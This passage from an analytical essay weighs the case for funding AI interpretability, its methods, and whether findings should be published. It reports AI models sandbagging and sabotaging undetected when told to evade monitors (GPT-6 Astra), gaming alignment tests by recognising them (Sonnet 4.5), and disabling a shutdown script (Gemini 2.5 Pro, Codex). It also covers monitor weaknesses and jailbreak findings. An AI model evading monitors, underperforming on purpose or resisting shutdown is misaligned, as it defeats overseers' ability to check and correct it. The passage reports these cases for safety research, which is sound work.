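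Amodei's argument is weak as a prediction about the market. It is also strange as a threat, because a company with a valuable lead would normally keep quiet about it rather than give rivals time to catch up. His warning makes more sense if he wants the research done more than he wants the advantage, or if he expects the advantage to be small. It is also partly advertising, since Amodei invites readers in the same part of the essay to apply for jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, and a bank's executives could learn from it which supplier cares about explanations. Overall, it reads as a sincere appeal for more research, phrased so that a competitor could justify the expense to its investors.

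Competitors have since invested, and every frontier developer now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing, according to Axios. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include classifiers that check the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse. Amodei asked for this kind of investment, but it doesn't show that his commercial argument persuaded them. OpenAI built the classifiers to stop misuse, and a safety team would want them even if no customer asked for an explanation.

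Amodei has an interest in promoting interpretability, because Anthropic made it central to the company from the start and gains if customers and governments come to regard it as the mark of a responsible developer. Anthropic has also filed an S-1, the document a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The argument about deception doesn't depend on who makes it, but Amodei's interest is a good reason to discount his forecasts of how soon the research will produce useful results.

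### Whether analysis makes better models

Another argument for investing is scientific. People who understand how a system works can usually improve it and may learn something from it. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts defends this view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He replies to six objections that he often hears.

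Some sceptics think the project is hopeless because the best models will always be too complex for any useful explanation. Potts replies that biologists aren't discouraged by living things, and that neural networks should be easier to study because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can measure every number in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a brain. This makes experiments easier, but it doesn't make the explanations any shorter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also compares the work to neuroscience but is less optimistic. He writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a model, but that no description people can fully understand captures what the model does overall.

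Other sceptics regard AI as engineering and would rather improve models by trial and error than wait for a theory. Potts thinks this is like an epidemiologist claiming not to need genetics. He accepts that caution about investing may be reasonable, but says that if he were cautious, he would hope somebody else took the opposite view. This is the free-rider problem from the worked example, in which each company would rather let another pay.

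Potts also rejects the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved any models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to, and used it to find an image classifier that beat the previous best. Later, researchers discovered "induction heads", which let a language model predict that a repeated phrase will continue as it did before. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model supply "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". That discovery led to better state space models, which read text with a compact running memory and are an alternative to the usual design.

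Potts uses a similar example to answer an objection based on the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. By that logic, if interpretability only produced clever custom designs, larger and simpler models would soon overtake them. Potts's example is how models keep track of word order. Early versions of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gave each position in the text its own fixed label. Researchers studied what the models had learned, saw the limits of this scheme and replaced it with others that scaled better. The new schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible, which more computing power alone would not have done.

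These are real successes, but Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal, improvised analysis of how networks learn. He says that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of this kind. By that definition, almost any good engineer does interpretability, and a company could agree with him without hiring specialists to trace circuits. The examples also don't show what each improvement cost, or how many similar studies produced no improvement. They show that looking inside models can help, but not that it justifies a large budget.

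Potts makes a more modest case for investing than Amodei does, and it is easier to defend. In August 2025 he felt that he still had no success story to point to on safety, where the case most needs evidence. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would spend massively on adversarial testing and rely on it in the near term. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

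Interpretability may also help researchers learn from models built for science. Amodei mentions models that predict DNA and protein sequences well without giving biologists any insight into why. If a model accurately predicted which mutations are harmful, for instance, researchers who found the pattern it relies on might learn a new fact about genes. Amodei says recent papers have made it clear that interpretability can help here. This is probably the easiest benefit to check, because a biologist can test the proposed pattern in a laboratory. But much of the benefit goes to biology, so it gives a drug company or a public funder a better reason to pay for the research than it gives a company that sells chatbots.

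### When written reasoning stops being enough

For most of 2025, a developer could object that monitoring a model's chain of thought was already a cheaper way to see what it was thinking. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called such monitoring promising but imperfect and recommended more research on it.

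Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking its models. He argues that as long as OpenAI doesn't train the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of the text. A model that does much of its hard thinking in writing would then reveal much of what it was doing.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that reading a model's chain of thought was becoming a less dependable way to monitor it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking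 text. It concluded that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading the chain of thought.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The evidence on evasion makes that result harder to interpret, because fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less effective monitoring. Suppose Sol misbehaves 200 times and the monitors catch 90% of the cases, which gives 180 flags. If Astra gets 90 flags, it might have misbehaved 100 times with the monitors still catching 90%, or 200 times with the monitors catching only 45%. OpenAI's other alignment tests make the first explanation more likely.

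Pachocki expects the problem to continue, for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Anthropic has seen this last change in Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words. Lindsey gives the decline of monitoring as one reason for his team's new priorities.

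Future models could be designed in ways that make their reasoning harder to read. Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before producing a word. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people couldn't read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

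This is the best new argument for investing, and Anthropic's commercial interest can't account for it, because OpenAI had relied on the cheaper method and had little to gain by announcing that its flagship model was harder to monitor. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, reached the same conclusion that week, writing that auditing was getting really hard and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. Pachocki also gives a business reason that Amodei's essay lacks. He expects general AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring. If he is right, a company that can't monitor its next model may have to delay it, so research on monitoring would be worth funding even if no customer ever pays for an explanation.

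The argument supports finding some way to read a model's activations, but not necessarily reverse-engineering the whole network. Pachocki wants to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors with direct access to the network's internals, and he still hopes to make written reasoning easier to monitor again. A linear probe might be enough for many of these purposes. A company could accept everything OpenAI reported about Astra and still fund a few dozen probes instead of a large team looking for circuits.

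### What they ask of governments

Amodei's mildest request is for disclosure rules, which he thinks would help companies learn from each other and make them compete to look responsible. Some places now have laws that require developers to disclose their safety practices. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* supports disclosure rules but warns that disclosure might not be enough to rank companies by their efforts. It suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could develop standard measures, though this may be premature.

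The memo mainly recommends that the American government fund interpretability research through grants, prizes and tax credits, and make it a strategic priority. It also proposes that federal agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Under these agreements, government experts would look for security weaknesses, and the researchers would try to explain and fix them.

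The case for public funding is in tension with the competitive argument. The memo would place interpretability among research areas that industry is unlikely to fund because the commercial returns may not be immediate. If Amodei were right about a unique commercial advantage, companies would need less help. Both arguments could still be partly right. A company has good reason to pay for a monitor for its own model but much less reason to pay for basic theory that all its rivals can read, so subsidies make most sense for the theory.

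The memo also recommends that agencies prefer interpretable models when they buy AI for high-stakes work, by counting a lack of understanding as a cost. Suppose one supplier offers an opaque model for $10 million and another a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency adds $2 million to the first bid for opacity, the second supplier wins. This would create the demand for explanations that Amodei hopes to find in the market. But nobody yet knows how to tell which of two frontier models is more interpretable, or by how much, so the $2 million would be a guess.

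Like Amodei, the memo's author contrasts the slow progress of interpretability with the speed of AI. The memo attributes the 5-to-10-year estimate to "AI companies", but the estimate's only source is Amodei's essay, so the two documents are not independent evidence for it.

Amodei's most distinctive request is for export controls on chips. He thinks they could secure a lead of one or two years over China, but by his own dates, the interpretability research would be hard to finish in that time. If the powerful AI systems he expects were otherwise due in 2027, a two-year delay would last until 2029, while his estimate for an "MRI" for AI models starts in 2030. The plan works only if the research goes faster than he expects or the systems come later.

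A lead also helps only if companies use it to slow down, and in 2025 Amodei was "quite skeptical" that they would, even within democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. Companies may be becoming more willing. Anthropic has given itself until 15 January 2027 to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and wants governments to make such standards mandatory.

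The controls would also hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. Amodei counts his support for them among the positions that have hurt Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that those positions did, while noting that OpenAI has stopped supporting such controls. Whatever Amodei's motive, the controls would not guarantee more interpretability research, because companies could use the whole lead to build stronger models.

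## The case for spending less, or for simpler methods

Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind interpretability team that in 2025 gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. He wants researchers to use simpler methods, but he doesn't want companies to cut their spending. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants them to cut it because he thinks they should assume the research will fail. Other critics worry that even partly successful research may take money and talent from better safety work, and that partial explanations may make a company too confident in its model.

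### Google DeepMind's turn to simple methods

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey's team at Anthropic that influenced Nanda. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Lindsey's team calculated the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference from the model's activations during the tests partly suppressed the recognition, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

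Subtracting *v* might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, if *v* also contained concepts related to behaving badly. Nanda, Smith and colleagues doubt this happened but think researchers should check for it. They were impressed by how little anyone had to understand about Sonnet to repair a broken safety test. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, did no better than this subtraction.

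The Google DeepMind team had also been disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant error, and there is no sign that this error will disappear. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes experiments like suppressing the Texas features harder to interpret. Models now also write long chains of thought and use outside tools, so explaining one answer may require covering many separate runs of the network. These advances in models have also made them more useful to study, because they now show behaviour that researchers had mostly theorised about, such as recognising when they are being tested.

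The team's remedy is to judge research by "proxy tasks". Nanda wants to stop future models from acting differently during tests, but he can't experiment on models that don't exist yet, so suppressing the behaviour in Sonnet serves as a proxy. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researcher that the real goal is closer. The team's work on sparse autoencoders in early 2024 did not meet this standard. The researchers were reducing the reconstruction error, but they couldn't say what reducing it without eliminating it would allow anyone to do.

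Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly chosen test but miss strategic deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's new approach, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the further it is likely to drift from the goal.

Once they have a task, Nanda, Smith and colleagues try the simplest methods first. They did this when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. It occasionally did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, so the team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown came first, the model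 always complied, and they did not need to examine its activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after a similar clarification.

This way of working suits a company that has to control its costs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda pointed out that a monitor that doubled the cost of running Gemini would double the budget Google needs to run it. He is enthusiastic about linear probes partly because they are cheap enough to use every time the model runs. Nanda, Smith and colleagues deny that they changed direction to prove their worth to Google, and note that people outside the AI companies had made much the same case. Their denial is believable, but a finance director could still use their examples to argue for a smaller team.

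Nanda doesn't draw that conclusion. He used to think interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a "medium big deal". He sees no realistic prospect of understanding a model well enough to guarantee that it isn't deceptive, but he doesn't expect any other method to guarantee this either.

### Whether anyone can plan useful research

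In a comment on the team's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that asking in advance how research will be useful steers people away from the most important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and a requirement to show results within ten years might have led them to work on something else.

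Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks such work can reduce the risk should generally favour it. Ngo accepted that incremental work might reduce the risk, but thinks this would take luck. He prefers principled work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and mechanistic interpretability is one of only two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good to him.

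Ngo's historical examples are of limited use in setting a budget, because they include only the curious people who found something. Nanda, Smith and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the greatest breakthroughs and want part of the field to keep doing it, but they think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. Their rule is to explore freely for about two weeks, then look for a task on which the findings make a difference, and usually move on if they can't find one.

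The experiment on Sonnet is the best example offered for that rule, but it doesn't show that the limits help, because Lindsey's team follows its curiosity much more freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Nanda, Smith and colleagues may be right that this team's strengths justify the freedom and that most researchers would do better with tighter limits.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that research on a model's internals costs more than testing it from outside. If both have to improve the same safety score, the interpretability projects that survive will be those that beat the cheaper methods, even if others taught researchers more about the model. Nanda, Smith and colleagues have a partial answer, because a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal,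 and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. But a product team that needs a working monitor by next month has little reason to choose such a task.

### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of sparse models, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published a few days after the Google DeepMind announcement. He was giving his personal opinion, not OpenAI's.

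Gao compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step, may notice several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when a model's outward behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether the model is scheming.

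Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from today's models. A developer who doesn't know why a safety method works can't predict when it will stop working, just as someone who fixed a program by changing settings until it worked can't predict when it will break again. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point. The Google DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current ones if they arrive soon, which would make this less of a problem.

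Gao argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. For example, a researcher can write an explanation of when a feature becomes active, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures Gao and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He thinks this shows plenty of room for improvement, but a sceptic could reasonably conclude that full understanding is still very far away.

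Results on the weaker measures have improved. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence, such as "Mary" rather than "John". The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI's sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favors the newer work, as Gao acknowledges, because OpenAI trained its models to be readable, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one. Gao next hopes to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, an early and very small predecessor of today's models.

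One commenter replied that full understanding is probably unattainable because no person can hold all the detail of a model in mind. The commenter argued that even someone with plenty of time to answer a single question would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that made the answer wrong. The commenter also saw little reason to call the work ambitious if Gao only wants more reliable answers than simple methods give. Gao admits that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

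Another commenter thought that simple methods can ultimately achieve less than ambitious research. Using an internal signal to correct a model may make that signal unreliable, as with Amodei's hidden exam, whereas a developer who understood what caused the problem could correct it directly. This is a good reason to continue some ambitious research, though the benefit depends on that research succeeding before developers need it.

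### Complexity and a poor record

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject mechanistic interpretability as a goal. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that no part shows alone. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by measuring every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should study models at a higher level than neurons and circuits.

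The comparison doesn't show which level is best to study. Biologists study genes and cells without starting from subatomic particles, and a circuit might be more like a gene than a particle.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression is stronger. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily grasp might take up less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times smaller. If such a short explanation captured everything the model did, a far simpler model could presumably have done the same job. A useful summary therefore has to leave things out, and they expect it to lose the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

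This is a good argument against any claim to have fully explained a model, but it is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. The explanation of the Dallas answer, for example, is short, and it held up in the California swap. Nanda, Smith and colleagues largely accept the point about rare cases. They think networks contain some readable structure and many messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made little progress on the messy part.

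Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, a popular method, are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision. When researchers replaced some of a model's layers with random values, the maps barely changed, so they can't have shown much of what the model had learned. In another study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different set of sentences. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but the team's explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

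These failures should make a company cautious about any new method. But Potts would reply that interpretability has already led to better models. The essay also came out before Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 and doesn't estimate what each project cost, so readers can't compare the poor returns with the spending.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. The subtraction that Lindsey's team used on Sonnet is a closely related method. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he has some interest in promoting it, but the success on Sonnet supports his recommendation. When Google DeepMind announced its change of direction, he thanked Nanda for making the change openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Hendrycks and Nanda give much of the same practical advice, although Hendrycks would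 shrink the mechanistic side of the field and Nanda would redirect it.

### Doubts about the routes to safety

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked how interpretability research would make anyone safer if it worked. He went through 20 possible answers that Nanda had compiled and rejected most of them, though he admitted that he had stated some of his claims too strongly.

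Segerie focuses most on detecting deception, the usual reason for doing the research. Amodei hopes that a scan could reveal a deceptive model, but Segerie argues that the model may contain no deceptive plan to find. He uses an example from Evan Hubinger, in which a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle because it has never needed one. Similarly, a model might seize power at its first chance without having considered it before, so even a perfect scan before then would find no such plan.

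Another proposal is to list all of a model's features and check them for dangerous ones. Segerie objects that features aren't dangerous individually. A model with a feature for guns may just be good at recognising guns. Dangerous abilities such as hacking come from combinations of harmless parts, and removing those parts would damage the model. He also thinks researchers who found a large set of components for hacking would learn only that the model can hack, which they could have learned from an ordinary test.

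Later evidence counts against one of Segerie's views and partly supports another. He doubted that people could learn anything new by studying a network's internals, and used the chess program AlphaZero as an example. Google DeepMind researchers have since extracted a strategic concept from AlphaZero and taught it to grandmasters, as Nanda told 80,000 Hours, though he knows of no other case like it. Segerie also predicted that if Google DeepMind ever caught a model deceiving people, it would probably be through ordinary prompting. The team's investigation of Gemini and the shutdown script did not involve deception, but it did rely on prompts and written reasoning.

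Segerie's preferred alternative, monitoring the reasoning that models write out, now looks less secure than it did. He thought there was about a 60% chance that the first human-level systems would have to do their dangerous planning in readable text. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that this kind of monitoring is getting weaker. Segerie recognized that it might not last, and wanted regulation and further research to keep models reasoning in plain English. Kokotajlo's proposed industry standard would serve the same purpose.

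### Lost opportunities and false confidence

Even when interpretability works, it can also draw people away from other safety work. Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 final projects on a training course for safety researchers in June 2023 were about interpretability, and that interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as others. He thought many of these people would do more good elsewhere, for example by attacking models to find weaknesses or by working on regulation. However, these figures describe students, not company budgets, and some of the students might not have entered AI safety if interpretability had been less attractive.

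For a company, the relevant comparison is between what one more researcher would add to each team. If 50 people already test a model from outside and 5 study its internals, the 51st tester may find little that the others missed. Barez and colleagues recommend that before investing heavily in interpretability, funders estimate how much safety it would add and compare that with other uses of the money. This is sensible advice, but nobody can estimate this very precisely.

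The cost also rises with the size of the model. Training the kind of transcoder used in the Dallas study can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. Barez and colleagues warn against a "complete understanding" trap, in which developers hold back useful products until they can explain them fully. This seems unlikely now, since even Amodei doesn't propose that Anthropic do this.

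A more immediate danger is false confidence. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception. Suppose the team had put the chance that the model was deceptive at 10%, and that a deceptive circuit was equally likely to be anywhere in the network. Even if the team was certain to recognise the circuit in the part it examined, its estimate should fall only to about 7%. Teams usually don't know what share they have examined, so they can't do even this calculation.

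Careful explanations can also prove incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how some small networks had learned group operations, mathematical rules for combining two things into a third. Another group argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered an alternative. In 2025, a third group showed that both accounts were incomplete and proposed a broader one. Specialists needed three attempts to explain a toy network, so a company should be careful about claiming to have explained a frontier model.

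Tools based on these explanations can fail without warning. For example, a steering direction that reduces abusive language in English tests may do nothing about new slang or other languages. Barez and colleagues want reports to state exactly what researchers examined, and developers to combine internal methods with outside testing. A company may be tempted to be vaguer, because a broad claim of safety helps sell the model. Segerie suspects that some safety research already serves mainly to make building more powerful AI look legitimate.

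Behavioural tests can create false confidence too. The 0% score for Sonnet 4.5 came from such tests, and a method that used the model's internals showed that the score was wrong. The risk of false confidence is a good reason to use several methods and describe them honestly, but a weak reason to spend less on interpretability.

### What the disagreement depends on

Some of the dispute is about whether full understanding is achievable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that full understanding would be worth 100, and that simple methods have a 60% chance of producing a benefit of 10, for an expected value of 6. The ambitious research is then the worse choice if its chance of success is 5%, for an expected value of 5, and the better choice if its chance is 10%, for an expected value of 10. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell 5% from 10%, so well-informed people can choose differently without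 either side making an obvious mistake.

The time available also matters. If the ambitious research needs ten years, and there is an even chance that dangerous systems arrive before it finishes, its value falls from 10 to 5 and the simple methods are again the better choice. The Google DeepMind team places significant weight on AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, arriving within two to five years. It would still want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research with regular tests makes faster progress. Defenders of ambitious work reply that AI systems may soon do much of the research, which would shorten the ten years.

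People also disagree about whether a simple detector counts as understanding. Nanda, Smith and colleagues classify the experiment on Sonnet as a use of the model's internals rather than as interpretability, but don't mind what others call it. The distinction affects budgets because a detector is cheap, while finding out why it works, and therefore when it will fail, may be very expensive.

Detectors sometimes provide a little of that understanding. Nanda's team tested probes on jailbreaks and found that a jailbroken model often still represents a request as harmful while helping with it. The jailbreak had interfered with the step from recognising harm to refusing. The team learned from this where to place a monitor, but not how well it would work against people trying to defeat it. Attackers had had little opportunity to try when Nanda spoke to 80,000 Hours.

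## Whether findings should be published

Nanda described his team's jailbreak findings in a public interview, so both other developers and people who write jailbreaks can now use them. Most of the debate about publishing interpretability research concerns a less direct danger, the unintended help that published safety research gives to people building stronger models ("capabilities externalities").

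### What openness gains

Interpretability results are easy to get wrong, and publication lets other people find the mistakes. Researchers discovered that two explanations of how small networks handle group operations were incomplete, and they could do so because each team had published enough for the next one to check. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), a post by the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, adds that people who expect to publish take more care to explain their findings and make sure they are robust.

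Publishing findings also helps train newcomers. Barez and colleagues released code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods in their survey, so that readers can learn by running the experiments themselves. People without their own frontier model can apply a published method to an open model, and they do not have to train a transcoder if the developer also releases its trained tools.

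Publishing also helps researchers' careers, because newcomers get noticed through their papers and academics need papers to advance. A company that banned publication would find it harder to hire these people, and would lose the hiring gain in the worked example. Open work also lets competitors' employees cooperate, as when staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined Sharkey and colleagues in signing a list of unsolved problems.

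### How publication could speed up AI

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability research might help developers build stronger models. The most direct is that an attempt to make a network more readable might also make it more capable. They knew of no case where this had happened. OpenAI's later sparse models are easier to read but need far more computation than ordinary ones.

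A finding might also give someone the idea for a better design. Two papers had already cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this. Finally, tools might shorten trial and error, because an engineer who can see whether a model has learned a concept doesn't have to wait for a full set of tests before adjusting the training.

Nobody can withdraw a finding once others have read it. Hobbhahn and Chan think most people in machine learning care more about capabilities or their careers than about safety, so a widely read paper mostly reaches people who might use it to build stronger models.

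They also suspect that interpretability's usefulness for safety and for capabilities will grow together. A contributor to their post who signed as Lucius thinks researchers may need to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by hand. He expects such knowledge to bring massive improvements in capabilities, because developers found current designs largely by guesswork. If he is right, the field's harmless record is not very reassuring, because the research may just not be good enough yet to help anybody.

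A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about the H3 architecture, went further and called the whole field harmful. The commenter reasoned that improving capabilities is easier than making AI safe and more people work on it, so capabilities researchers will make more use of any new finding. Another participant pointed out that this doesn't follow. Capabilities research may be easier because there are many ways to make progress, in which case one more way adds little, while a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could be worth much more.

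### The 2023 publication test

Hobbhahn and Chan propose comparing how easily a finding advances alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) with how much it could advance capabilities, then choosing the audience based on the result. The options, from smallest audience to largest, are a private document for a trusted circle, a post on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (where an unusually high share of readers care about safety), a public preprint, and a major conference. Findings that could greatly help capabilities should go only to the trusted circle at first, while low-risk findings can go to everyone.

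Even a finding that helps safety more than capabilities could do more good if it were shared privately than if it were published. Suppose safety researchers need another 60 months but dangerous systems will arrive in 48, so the safety work will be 12 months late. The table gives invented numbers for how many months each finding would save safety researchers and capabilities researchers.

| Finding | Published: months saved for safety / capabilities | Safety then late by | Shared privately: months saved for safety / capabilities | Safety then late by |
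|---|---|---|---|---|
| General theory of how networks learn | 10 / 12 | 14 | 5 / 1 | 8 |
| Detector for one harmful behaviour | 2 / 0 | 10 | 1 / 0 | 11 |
| Analysis tool | 8 / 4 | 8 | 2 / 0 | 10 |

Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights like the general theory the riskiest, because they can lead to major changes in how developers design and train networks. A breakthrough on superposition, for example, might make models much easier to interpret but also cut the computation transformers need tenfold. Nanda, who contributed an opinion to the post, thinks a better understanding of superposition is well worth the risk. In the table, publishing the theory becomes the better choice if it saves capabilities researchers less than 6 months, rather than the assumed 12, so he and a more cautious colleague could use the same test and disagree only about how many months publication would save.

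A detector is safer to publish because it doesn't tell anyone how to design a stronger network. The main danger is that developers might train their models against it. Amodei warned against this when he compared interpretability to a hidden exam, and Hobbhahn and Chan therefore want to keep some safety tests in reserve. One compromise would be to publish the method and results but hold back some of the trained detectors.

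The analysis tool is the hardest of the three to judge, because an engineer can use it to find a dangerous behaviour or to fix a commercial weakness. Publication comes out better in the table because outsiders would use the tool and improve it. The table assumes that the tool would save capabilities researchers 4 months. If it saved them more than 6, private sharing would be better.

Nobody can reliably fill in this table before publishing. Past experience is also a poor guide, because a few findings probably account for most of the benefit and harm. A team that has published five harmless papers has learned little about whether the sixth will be harmless.

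Nanda thinks choosing what to research matters more than choosing whom to share it with, since most work that would do harm if published is probably not worth doing. He regards "do no harm" as an unrealistic standard for a field that needs many more people, including some who are excited about capabilities. Stephen Casper, who led the paper on audit access, agrees that it may often be best to avoid research that is too risky to publish. If such research is done, he wants it done by people who don't stand to profit from it. That would exclude many researchers at AI companies, who often own shares in their employer.

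### Soares's case for closing successful research

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued for more secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported the research and guessed that it wasn't yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field made enough progress to matter, researchers would discover serious capability improvements before they learned enough to make AI safe. They would therefore have to start working in private before they made those discoveries.

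Soares would like people from different organisations to form a network in which they share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He concedes that sharing insights less widely slows research, and that closing the field now would hold back growth he considers important. Openness could in principle bring powerful AI sooner and still improve humanity's chances, though he doubts that it does. He also thinks that making direct capabilities research private is much more urgent. He leaves the decision to the researchers and mainly wants them to accept that there is a trade-off.

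One commenter replied that Soares underestimates the harm of secrecy because he imagines interpretability as a series of insights. If it is mostly a set of tools, the commenter argued, it will improve as cars and software libraries did, through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then easily look inside their models. I think the commenter is right about tools and Soares is right about general theories.

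It is also hard to know when to stop publishing the research. Lucius wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements and ways of vetting each other early, because doing so during a crisis would waste time.

The harder problem is that many of the best candidates for Soares's network work for companies that build frontier models. An Anthropic researcher who kept the network's promise might have to withhold a useful insight from the colleagues training the next Claude, and Soares doesn't explain in his short post how to handle that conflict. Another commenter worried that if cautious researchers held back, the fastest progress would come from people who see no danger.

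### Induction heads and H3

The main historical example of a capabilities externality began with induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated phrase such as "Mrs Dalloway". First, an earlier attention head adds to each word information about the word before it, so "Dalloway" carries a record of following "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head uses that record to find "Dalloway" and copies it into the prediction.

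*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Anthropic researchers, reported that induction heads form during training just as models suddenly get better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers proposed that these heads might account for most of this ability in large models, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used this research to improve state space models, a rival to the transformer. A transformer's attention compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. A state space model instead keeps a memory of fixed size, which it updates at each word and uses to compute its output. Its computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but such models were worse than transformers at predicting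 language.

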